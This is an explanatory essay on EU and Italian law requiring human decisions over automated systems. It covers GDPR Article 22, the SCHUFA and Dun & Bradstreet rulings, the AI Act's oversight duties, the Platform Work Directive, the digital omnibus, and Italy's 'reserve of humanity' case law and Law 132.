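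Metzinger says the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, asked to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The final guidelines discussed scoring and weapons as "critical concerns", a term that implies companies should be careful rather than stop.

This is one participant's account, and the disagreement may not have been only about profit. The red line against AI that people cannot understand would have been very hard to apply. Researchers said in the CNIL's debates that nobody could explain the results of the latest machine-learning systems. Read strictly, the rule could have banned software that helps radiologists find tumours, even if trials showed that it worked. The red lines against scoring and autonomous weapons were much clearer, so this difficulty doesn't explain why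 they were dropped too.

Industry was divided, since Bergmann worked for a company. But when an expert group looks for wording everyone can accept, each member has some power to weaken the text. The cover of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) stated that the text did not prejudice any member's position on specific points. Tafani's charge of cultural capture fits this episode better than it fits the Rome Call, because here companies helped write the text as well as endorsing it.

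Metzinger also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time.

### What would "human-centric" forbid?

The Commission and its experts describe their approach as "human-centric". It's hard to name a decision that this term excludes, though it sounds demanding. Anna's bank could defend all five of its arrangements as human-centric. It could say that a loan officer listens to her, or that a fully automated system gives her an answer in seconds and benefits other customers by keeping their interest rate down.

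A more useful rule in the guidelines, and one that engineers can apply, is that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. How far testing can replace oversight depends on why people want control. If the aim is a system that people can safely rely on, good tests can replace some of the oversight. But testing can't replace a person when the aim is to give a prisoner the recognition that Susienka describes, because that recognition has to come from a person.

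General principles are also easy to write. A chapter by Giorgio Bongiovanni and Claudio Novelli in *Il diritto digitale* (Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Harvard review of 36 documents on AI principles, in which human control of technology was a recurring theme. A company that disliked one set of principles could choose another, and nobody would punish it for ignoring both. The EGE had already warned of "ethics shopping", in which developers move to wherever standards are lowest.

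Some later statements are more specific, such as the EDPS's 2025 practical advice on human reviewers. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, which does not bind companies either, rules out lethal decisions by machines, the kind of red line that the expert group removed.

### From principles to law

Defenders of these texts answer that the texts prepared the way for binding rules. Ragone describes five stages: CEPEJ's charter, the GDPR, the Commission's 2019 policy paper with the expert guidelines, the EU's AI Act, and Italy's AI law of 2025. On this account, the expert group's distinction between humans in the loop, on the loop and in command anticipated categories that the AI Act turned into legal duties.

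The ethics bodies were partly restating rules that already existed. The GDPR dates from 2016, two years before the charter, and France's ban from 1978. Demiaux and Si Abdallah complain that people who debate whether to regulate algorithms overlook some forty years of law on the subject.

The texts' influence on one another is easier to see. Floridi and colleagues used the EGE's statement as one of six sources for *AI4People*. Floridi then sat on the expert group, whose four principles were respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. These are four of the five principles in *AI4People*, which also includes a duty to do good. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) also acknowledges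 that the expert group's guidelines built on the EGE's work.

In June 2019 the expert group's second report, on policy, restored one of the dropped red lines by recommending a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. The AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring. The Act does not apply to military uses, so the red line against autonomous weapons never became part of EU law.

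## What does European Union law require?

Three EU laws address human control over civilian decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions in which no person takes part. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee systems it classes as high-risk. The Platform Work Directive, which covers delivery riders, drivers and others who find work through apps, goes furthest by reserving certain decisions for humans.

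### From a French ban to a European right

The French law of 1978 followed an outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. The law barred courts from relying on an automated profile at all when judging someone's conduct, but officials and companies could use one as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

The European Commission took up the idea when it proposed a common data protection law in 1990. It argued in its explanatory memorandum that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they cannot do so if a powerful institution decides from their "data shadow" alone. In its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission added that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Its example was an employer who rejects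 a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

The Commission had described automation bias, but the rule it obtained, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, did little to address the problem because it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official glanced at a score and gave it far too much weight, the decision was arguably not covered, because a person had taken part. Much of the later law is meant to cover such decisions.

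Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018. The old rule applied only when a system evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work, while the new one applies to decisions based on any solely automated processing of personal data. But the GDPR also allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, which the directive did not.

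### What counts as a solely automated decision?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them.

Four Uber drivers tested the principle that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found for three of them that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Uber had to prove that its reviewers played a meaningful part, which helps people who can't see how the company reached its decision.

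Legal effects include losing a social benefit or having a contract cancelled. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, decisions about credit, jobs, health care and education may affect someone just as seriously. Most targeted advertising does not, but the guidelines make an exception for someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans. Anna's refusal clearly is serious enough, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

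### Three exceptions, and what a person gets in return

An institution may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

Anna's bank would probably rely on the contract exception. Under the guidelines, "necessary" has a narrow meaning, so a bank should use a less intrusive method if it reasonably can. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may, under the same guidelines, need software to discard the irrelevant ones. A small bank with a dozen loan applications a day would have a much weaker case.

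The exception for consent is harder to use than it looks because consent must be freely given. If Anna could get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision, she would have little real choice. A bank that relies on consent therefore needs to offer another way to apply, which gives applicants something close to a right to opt out of automated decisions.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to the guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Anna could send a letter from the hospital, and somebody with the power to lend her the money would have to read it. However, the GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond, and up to three if the request is complicated, so she might still miss the wedding season.

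Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, the authorising law must contain safeguards. Article 22 itself does not require these to include a human reviewer, though the preamble recommends one. A parliament could allow a benefits office to suspend Marta's payments automatically, and her protection would then depend mostly on how well the parliament had drafted the law.

Article 22 also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health. Anna's stay in hospital is health data, so the bank would normally need her explicit consent, or a law allowing this for reasons of substantial public interest, before its automated model could use it. The rule protects applicants whose illness would count against them, but it also makes it harder to include the fact that would help Anna.

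### A prohibition, or a right someone has to claim?

Lawyers disagreed for years about what "the right not to be subject to" a decision means. If it is a right that Anna must invoke, the bank may automate its refusal until she objects. If it is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law by automating the decision when no exception applies, even if she never complains.

The wording favours reading the article as a right that people must claim, rather than a ban. The article appears in the GDPR's chapter on individuals' rights. A companion directive on police data, adopted on the same day, explicitly says such decisions are to be "prohibited", which suggests that the drafters would have used similar wording in the GDPR if they had intended a ban.

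But the exceptions make little sense on that reading. They would determine only whether people could object to an automated decision, yet people covered by the contract and consent exceptions can already demand a human reviewer. It would also be odd to require "explicit" consent if silence were enough to let the decision stand. The practical argument is even stronger, because a right that people must claim doesn't help those who don't know that a machine made the decision.

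The Working Party treated Article 22 as a prohibition. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU agreed, ruling that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies even if nobody invokes it.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

That ruling came in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held about her and how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that its customers made the decisions.

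The lender could also truthfully say that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, only the lender would have owed the woman an explanation, and it could not have given one. SCHUFA, which understood the score, would have had no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused to lend to consumers whose scores were too low.

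Article 22 can therefore now apply even when a human makes the final decision. The Commission worried in 1992 that human decision-makers would trust automated results too much, and such trust is now part of the reason for applying the article.

The ruling doesn't define "strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 55 because its staff look closely at each file. The score would clearly count as a decision at the first lender and perhaps not at the second, even though the agency did the same calculation for both. The agency's legal duties would then depend on how lenders use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

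### Dun & Bradstreet: an explanation someone can use

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

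The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

For Anna, such an explanation might be "with one missed repayment instead of two, we would have approved the loan". This gives her something to contest, which is why the court tied the explanation to the right to challenge the decision. But an explanation based on the model's data can't include the hospital stay, which those data leave out.

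Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets. The court held that they can't refuse an explanation for that reason alone. They must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

### What the AI Act expects of overseers

The AI Act covers credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and many other uses that it calls high-risk. It divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

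Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

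Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

The article requires the provider to enable an overseer to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the bankers and recruiters in the Commission's own experiment followed a discriminatory system as closely as a fair one even after a warning.

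None of this requires a person to decide anything about Anna. The AI Act would allow the fourth of the bank's five arrangements, in which a supervisor may step in. Article 22 treats that arrangement like full automation, because no person takes part in Anna's own case. A bank can therefore have exemplary oversight under the AI Act and still need an exception under Article 22.

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to pick a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most damage.

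A separate provision bars police who use live facial recognition in public places from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. The article containing this rule has applied since February 2025.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers significant decisions made "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because it doesn't include the word "solely", it also covers decisions made by an officer who consults a score first. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't entitle anyone to have a person reconsider the result.

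### Closing an account takes a human being

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. It has no exception for contracts or consent. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) describes this as a ban on "firing by algorithm".

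The rule makes urgent suspensions harder. If passengers report a driver for dangerous behaviour at three in the morning, the platform can't leave the suspension to its software. It must either have somebody on duty or let the driver keep working until somebody is. Large companies can afford a night shift more easily than small ones.

Software is still allowed to assign jobs and set pay. The words about equivalent harm matter because a platform could get rid of a courier by leaving the account open and no longer sending orders. Courts will have to decide how few orders amount to a dismissal.

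The directive also protects the people who oversee the system. Platforms must employ enough of them and give them the authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The Polish job counsellors who feared trouble if they changed a profile had no such protection. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that a system made or helped to make. The platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks, whereas Anna's bank would have a month or more.

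The directive doesn't define how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as human, so a platform could still hire someone to approve 400 terminations a day with little thought. But courts could ask, as the Dutch court did about Uber's reviewers, whether that person had the information and authority to reach a different result.

EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight states, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

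The delay matters because a directive requires governments to legislate and can't by itself impose duties on a private company. A courier in Milan can now insist that a person decide whether to close an account, while one in Berlin has to rely on Article 22 and existing German law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, where they can be fined. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

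### What the digital omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the EU's digital laws through a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several laws at once. The part on the AI Act has passed, while the part on the GDPR has not.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI part of the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, employment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers' stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

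Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections. If someone asks a company for an explanation today, the company could argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk.

Some systems may escape the duties for much longer. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply regardless. If Anna's bank installs its model in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged, it may never have to meet Article 14. That gives the bank a reason to avoid improvements, such as no longer using illness as a factor.

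Not all critics of the delay want stricter rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes lawmakers for postponing them instead of fixing them.

Article 22 of the GDPR was still unchanged in early December 2026. The European Commission has proposed changing the test for the contract exception so that a decision could count as "necessary" even if a person could have made it. It has also proposed replacing the article's language of a right with a list of conditions under which institutions may automate decisions.

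Governments were less keen on the rewriting. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the draft seemed to leave the article's structure alone. But the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the looser test in an explanatory passage, under which the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from automating it. Such a passage guides judges but lacks the force of an article.

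For credit decisions, the change could remove most of the prohibition's effect. A lender has to assess whether Anna can repay before it lends to her, so some decision is necessary for the contract. If it no longer matters legally that an officer could make that decision, the bank can automate it and offer her a review afterwards. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. Turki reports a similar concern that Uber could argue automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with the drivers.

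The Commission defends the change by arguing that the present test is uncertain, and companies do need to know before they build a system whether they may automate a decision. Anna would keep her right to contest the result, but the law would no longer assume that a person should normally decide first.

Another proposed change could make that remaining right harder to use. Turki explains that companies could gain broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data made for purposes such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers have used such requests to find out how Uber's systems treated them. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, adds that this would also weaken the Platform Work Directive, even though its text would stay the same, because workers rely on the GDPR for additional information and evidence.

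The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November.

### Which rules demand a human decision?

| Rule | Must a person decide? | Position in December 2026 |
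|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, where no exception applies | Yes, if the decision is significant | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22, contract or consent exception | No, but a person must review the decision on request | In force; the contract test may loosen |
| GDPR, Article 22, decision authorised by law | Only if that law says so | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, but a person must be able to intervene | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
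| AI Act, two-person check on biometric matches | Two people must confirm the match | Postponed to December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, but the deployer must explain the decision | In force on paper |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Yes, to suspend or close an account | National law in only a few states |

The Platform Work Directive creates an exclusion, one of the three forms of a right to a human decision. Article 22 also begins as an exclusion, but its exceptions for contracts and consent, which cover a large share of commercial decisions, turn it into a right to contest. The AI Act mostly regulates the system and the people who oversee it, and outside biometrics it offers little to someone who wants a person to make the decision.

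EU law does not match the strength of the protection to the seriousness of the harm. A courier in Italy can insist that a human decide whether to suspend their account, even for a day. Marta could lose her rent money through an automated decision authorised by national law, and EU law would not clearly guarantee that a person looked at her file. Her country's parliament and courts would have to provide that guarantee.

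## What is Italy's "reserve of humanity"?

If Marta lived in Italy, national law would protect her more than EU law does, at least on paper. The protection comes from a doctrine Italian lawyers call the reserve of humanity (*riserva di umanità*), which requires a human to make certain public decisions and answer for them.

The Declaration of Internet Rights, which a committee of the Italian Chamber of Deputies published in 2015, was a non-binding forerunner of the doctrine. It opposed basing court rulings or administrative decisions solely on automated profiling. That year, the education ministry used an algorithm to decide where thousands of teachers would work.

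### Teachers sent across the country

A school reform had authorised a one-off plan to give teachers permanent jobs, and the ministry carried it out in phases. *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019), a judgment of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, describes what happened to a group of teachers who were on the ranking lists for the province of Bari and had asked for upper secondary posts. The ministry offered them lower secondary posts in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. Weeks later, in the next phase, teachers ranked below them got jobs in their chosen subject and home province.

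The teachers could not find out how the algorithm worked. The ministry gave no reasons for its offers, and the teachers knew of no official who had looked at their individual situations. They went to court in January 2016 and initially lost. In August 2017 the Council of State ordered the ministry to reconsider their cases without relying on the software. By the 2018–19 school year they were all teaching in upper secondary schools.

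Some of the trouble may have come from the plan itself. The earlier phase filled existing vacancies, while the later one filled extra posts created by the reform. A high-ranked teacher had to take what was available in the earlier phase, and a lower-ranked one could then get a new post near home. A civil servant following the same plan by hand might have produced similar results. But the offers also seemed to breach the reform law, which required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferred provinces in order. Nobody could tell how much of the trouble the algorithm had caused without seeing it.

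### A rule that people wrote

The teachers won in April 2019, but not because a machine had decided their cases. The Council of State thought full automation should be encouraged for sorting large numbers of applications by objective criteria. It is faster and prevents a careless or dishonest official from interfering. The judges even treated it as a requirement of the constitutional principle of good administration.

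The judges objected to the secrecy. They held that an algorithm is a general administrative rule that people write and a machine only applies, so it must meet the same standards as other administrative rules, such as reasonableness and proportionality. The administration must disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it follows. It must also translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. Nobody could understand how the ministry's algorithm had allocated the posts, and that alone made the procedure unlawful.

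The judges also said that officials cannot hand their discretion to software. They have to exercise it while designing the system, which needs a definite answer for every possible case, even the most improbable. This is difficult because the designer has to think in advance of events like Anna's hospital stay, which a loan officer can deal with when she mentions it.

Ragone finds the main elements of the reserve of humanity already implicit in this ruling. The ruling did hold people responsible for the algorithm, but it did not require anyone to look at each teacher's case, and an agency that wanted to automate thousands of decisions could cite it in support.

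### May software exercise discretion?

Lower courts were more suspicious. Nicotra and Varone (2019) quote their doubts about whether the size and complexity of a procedure can justify handing it to an "entirely impersonal" mechanism that cannot assess individual cases. The regional administrative court for Lazio had ruled for another group of teachers in 2018, partly because an unknown algorithm had replaced the administration's work instead of assisting it. In *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (T.A.R. Lazio, 2019), the court stressed that the person affected, and then a judge, must be able to follow the administration's reasoning. The legal website that published this ruling noted that the Council of State's April judgment seemed partly to contradict it.

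The ministry appealed the 2018 ruling, arguing that the algorithm merely turned official instructions into mathematics. The Council of State rejected the appeal in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (Consiglio di Stato, 2019) because the ministry had assumed, but not shown, that the algorithm's results were lawful. But the judges distanced themselves from the lower court's references to Orwell and called for a less emotional approach.

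Administrative lawyers distinguish bound decisions, which the law fixes once the facts are known, from discretionary ones, which leave the official a choice. Issuing a bus pass to anyone over 70 is a bound decision, while deciding whether a café may put tables on a crowded square is usually discretionary. In December the Council of State saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions. It thought discretionary decisions could also benefit from them, especially those that depend on technical expertise.

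This is compatible with the April ruling if software may help with a discretionary decision but not make it. For example, software could estimate how many people cross the square at noon, and an official could decide how much that matters. The judges did not draw this line clearly, however. A town council could also try to automate the choice itself by having someone write the council's aims into the software. But that person would have to decide how much the café's income counts against the convenience of pedestrians, so the discretion would move to someone who might never have seen the square.

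### Three principles

The December judgment drew three principles from EU law, which Italian courts have repeated ever since:

- **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them, and to receive a meaningful account of its logic.
- **Non-exclusivity.** The process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated result.
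- **Non-discrimination.** Whoever runs the system must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

Suppliers cannot avoid the duty of transparency by claiming confidentiality. The judges reasoned that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that this requires. This rule is stricter than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit agencies, which allows some protection for trade secrets.

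The principle of non-exclusivity became the core of the reserve of humanity. The judges based it on Article 22 of the GDPR but did not mention that article's exceptions, one of which allows national law to authorise a fully automated decision. Their principle is therefore stricter for Italian public bodies than the GDPR is.

It is less clear how much human involvement the judges wanted. In the same judgment, they repeated that a procedure in which software leads directly to the final decision deserves encouragement if it only applies objective criteria. This is consistent with non-exclusivity only if it is enough that someone can reject a result, even if that person never looks at most of them.

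According to Ragone, judgment 881 of 2020 and another in 2021 confirmed the need for a readable explanation and a human contribution, but also exposed a difficulty with machine learning. The education ministry could presumably have written out the rules its algorithm followed, but nobody may be able to reconstruct how a more advanced system reached a result. Italian scholars still disagree about what knowability could mean in that case. A strict reading of the principle might keep some accurate systems out of public offices.

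### When software only helps

In June 2025 the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from software that only supports a person's decision. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza amministrativa*, quotes ruling number 4857, which treats such support as a traditional use of computers. Ragone explains that the ruling concerned the public contracts code, which wrote similar principles into the rules on public tenders in 2023. Those principles apply to algorithmic decisions but not to supporting software.

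The distinction makes sense for a spreadsheet, but it also gives agencies a reason to describe a system as support even when staff nearly always follow it. The software in the Polish job centres was officially only an aid, although counsellors hardly ever changed its results. Under this ruling, the people it sorted might have had no right to know how it worked.

Two days later, the court was stricter in a dispute about farm subsidies, *Sent. 06/06/2025, n. 4929* (Consiglio di Stato, 2025). Co-owners of land in Sardinia wanted to sue a man who was farming it and said he was their tenant. They asked the regional agency what subsidies he had received since 2015. The agency replied that a central system handled the subsidies with fully automated algorithms, and that only the private consortium running the system could extract the data, for a fee.

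The judges held that an agency responsible for managing and paying subsidies cannot withhold records on the grounds that it does not understand the software. It had to obtain them, although the co-owners would pay for the copies. The dispute was about access to documents, not who had decided on the subsidies. But Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, points out that a refusal would imply the agency had paid out money without having the basis for its decision at hand.

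Botti compares this with France, where parliament acted first. Since 2016, French law has required the administration to state in any individual decision based on an algorithm that one was used, and to explain the main rules on request. A students' union later challenged an exception for university admissions. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council allowed universities to keep their criteria secret during selection, but held that the criteria must be available once it ends. Italian teachers had to go to court to establish a similar right.

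Italian courts have since begun to use the doctrine's name. Cerioni (2026) quotes judgment 1895 of 2026, in which the Lazio court held that automated procedures may not set aside the "riserva di umanità". The judges based the requirement for human control on the constitution's guarantees of equality, the right of defence and good administration, as well as on ordinary statutes. Ragone adds that they used the EU's AI Act as an "evolving" guide to interpreting Italian law. Judges had mostly derived the principle from EU data protection law, but it now has Italian constitutional support that an amendment to the GDPR would not remove.

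The principle applies only once it is established that an automated system was used. Cerioni describes another dispute, about whether a competitor for a public contract was reliable, in which the public authority won because it had only carried out research and nobody had proved that it used AI. Someone who suspects that a machine decided their case may therefore lose before the court considers human control.

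### A limit on delegation

In *Riserva di umanità, intelligenza artificiale e funzione giurisdizionale alla luce dell'IA Act*, Gallone (2024) describes the reserve of humanity as a field that belongs exclusively to people. Gallone traces the term to the Spanish *reserva de humanidad*, which the legal scholar Ponce Solé used in 2019. Constitutional lawyers already used "reserve" for a field that belongs exclusively to one power, such as matters that only a statute may regulate.

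Gallone argues that the Italian constitution assumes human judges throughout. Judges are normally chosen by competition, cannot be removed from office at will, and must be impartial. They are subject only to the law, which some scholars take to mean that an algorithm's result cannot bind them. Others rely on a clause that nobody may be taken from their "natural" judge. The clause concerns courts established in advance by law, but these scholars suggest reading "natural" as the opposite of "artificial".

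This last reading is ingenious but not very convincing, since the constitution's drafters were not choosing between people and computers in 1947. The clause on independence gives better support because it explains why a judge may not be obliged to follow software, but it does not forbid a judge to consult software.

Gallone also cites Floridi's "decide-to-delegate" model, but it is less compatible with a reserve than the citation suggests. Floridi leaves people free to choose what they delegate, while a reserve forbids them to delegate some decisions. Under a reserve, an overworked court could not hand its judgments to a machine for a year as an experiment, even if it promised to stop afterwards.

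Ragone distinguishes the reserve from human oversight. The reserve concerns whether an institution may transfer a decision to a system at all, while oversight concerns who monitors the system, what training they have, and whether they can stop it. A benefits office could monitor its software perfectly and still violate the reserve if the software decided whose benefits to suspend.

Ragone proposes four tests for telling a real human decision from a nominal one. The person must have understood the system's limits, judged its result critically in light of the particular case, been able in practice to depart from it, and taken full legal responsibility. Luca, who has two minutes for Marta's file, passes only the last test. Passing it leaves him worse off, because he is responsible for a decision he had no chance to make properly.

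These tests resemble the conditions for meaningful human control, but they are stricter about who must meet them. Elena, who runs the redesigned fraud unit, could have meaningful control over payments that go out overnight without anyone reading the claims. But under Ragone's tests, an overnight suspension would not count as a human decision, no matter how well she understood the software, because nobody would have considered the claimant's circumstances.

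The case law supports Ragone's theory only in part. Ragone acknowledges that reading the rulings as a single line is partly a reconstruction in hindsight. The Council of State requires a human contribution and an authority that answers for the result, but it has not listed decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine. Ragone also says that only people can make certain evaluations "at the present stage" of technology and under current law. If that is the reason for the reserve, better machines could shrink it. The argument from responsibility would still hold, because even a very capable machine could not answer to a court.

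### What Law 132 leaves to people

Parliament wrote much of this into law in September 2025 with Law 132, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). The law promotes the use of AI in an "anthropocentric dimension", the principle that AI serves people and leaves important decisions to them.

| Article | Field | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
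| 3 | AI in general | Respect for human autonomy and decision-making power, with human oversight and intervention |
| 7 | Health care | AI supports diagnosis and treatment; medical professionals always make the decision |
| 14 | Public administration | AI is a tool that supports decisions; a person remains solely responsible for them |
| 15 | Courts | Judges make every decision on the law, the facts, the evidence and the ruling |
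| 6 | National security and defence | The law does not apply |

The rule for doctors would allow Swedish-style breast screening, in which at least one radiologist reads every scan, but it would not allow Utah's acne scheme once prescriptions started going out without a doctor's review.

Article 6 exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces when they act for national defence, and some police operations against threats to national security. They must still respect constitutional rights. Other rules therefore govern the decision to launch a missile, even though this law requires a human to decide on something as minor as an acne prescription.

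Article 14 would help Marta, because a benefits office could not let an AI system suspend her payments and treat the result as its decision. But the article covers only AI, and the law uses the AI Act's definition, under which a system infers from its input how to produce an output. Software that only applies fixed instructions may fall outside that definition. The teachers' case helped inspire the law, but the algorithm that sent them across the country could well be software of this kind. If so, they would still have to rely on the courts' principles.

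Article 14 and the June 2025 ruling on support software also leave a gap between them. If AI may only support decisions, an agency could argue that the principles for algorithmic decisions never apply to its AI. Article 14 partly prevents this by requiring agencies to let people know how the AI works and to keep its use traceable.

### Does the law go beyond the AI Act?

The AI Act sets rules for how institutions supervise high-risk systems, but Ragone reads Articles 14 and 15 of the Italian law as forbidding institutions to delegate certain decisions to AI at all.

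This is hard to accept without qualification because, under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act "for artificial intelligence systems" and general-purpose models. Another provision requires courts to interpret the whole law in accordance with the Act.

Suppose a town council wants an AI system to decide on parking permits, with a supervisor who can intervene. The AI Act would probably allow this. But if Article 14 of the Italian law means what it appears to mean, the council must have a person decide and use the system only as support. That looks like a new obligation, which Article 3(5) rules out. If Article 3(5) prevails, Article 14 is little more than a statement of good intentions.

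The two can be reconciled by reading Article 3(5) as a promise to those who build and sell AI systems. Gallone notes that the AI Act regulates AI mainly as a product on the European market and leaves each country to choose whether its courts use it. On this reading, Italy has added no requirements for AI systems, but has limited how its own officials and judges exercise public power. But the AI Act also imposes duties on institutions that use AI, so regulating a product is not fully separate from regulating a public office.

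This reading is still the better one, because the alternative would leave Articles 14 and 15 with almost no effect. But it helps only people dealing with the state. For private companies such as Anna's bank, respect for "human decision-making power" in Article 3 adds little or nothing to the duties they already have under EU law.

### The judge's assistant

Article 15 contains the law's most detailed reserve. Ragone says it expressly excludes predictive justice, meaning software that forecasts how a court will rule, but Article 15 does not use that term. It forbids leaving the ruling to such software but does not clearly forbid a judge from looking at a forecast before writing the ruling.

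The law also lets the justice ministry regulate AI for organising court services, for ancillary administrative work and for the "simplification of judicial work". The last phrase could cover many uses, including summarising case files. A judge with a 3,000-page file might ask an AI system for a 20-page summary, and the summary might omit a witness who saw the defendant in another town. The judge could then weigh the evidence carefully and make every decision, as Article 15 requires, but would be considering only the evidence included in the summary.

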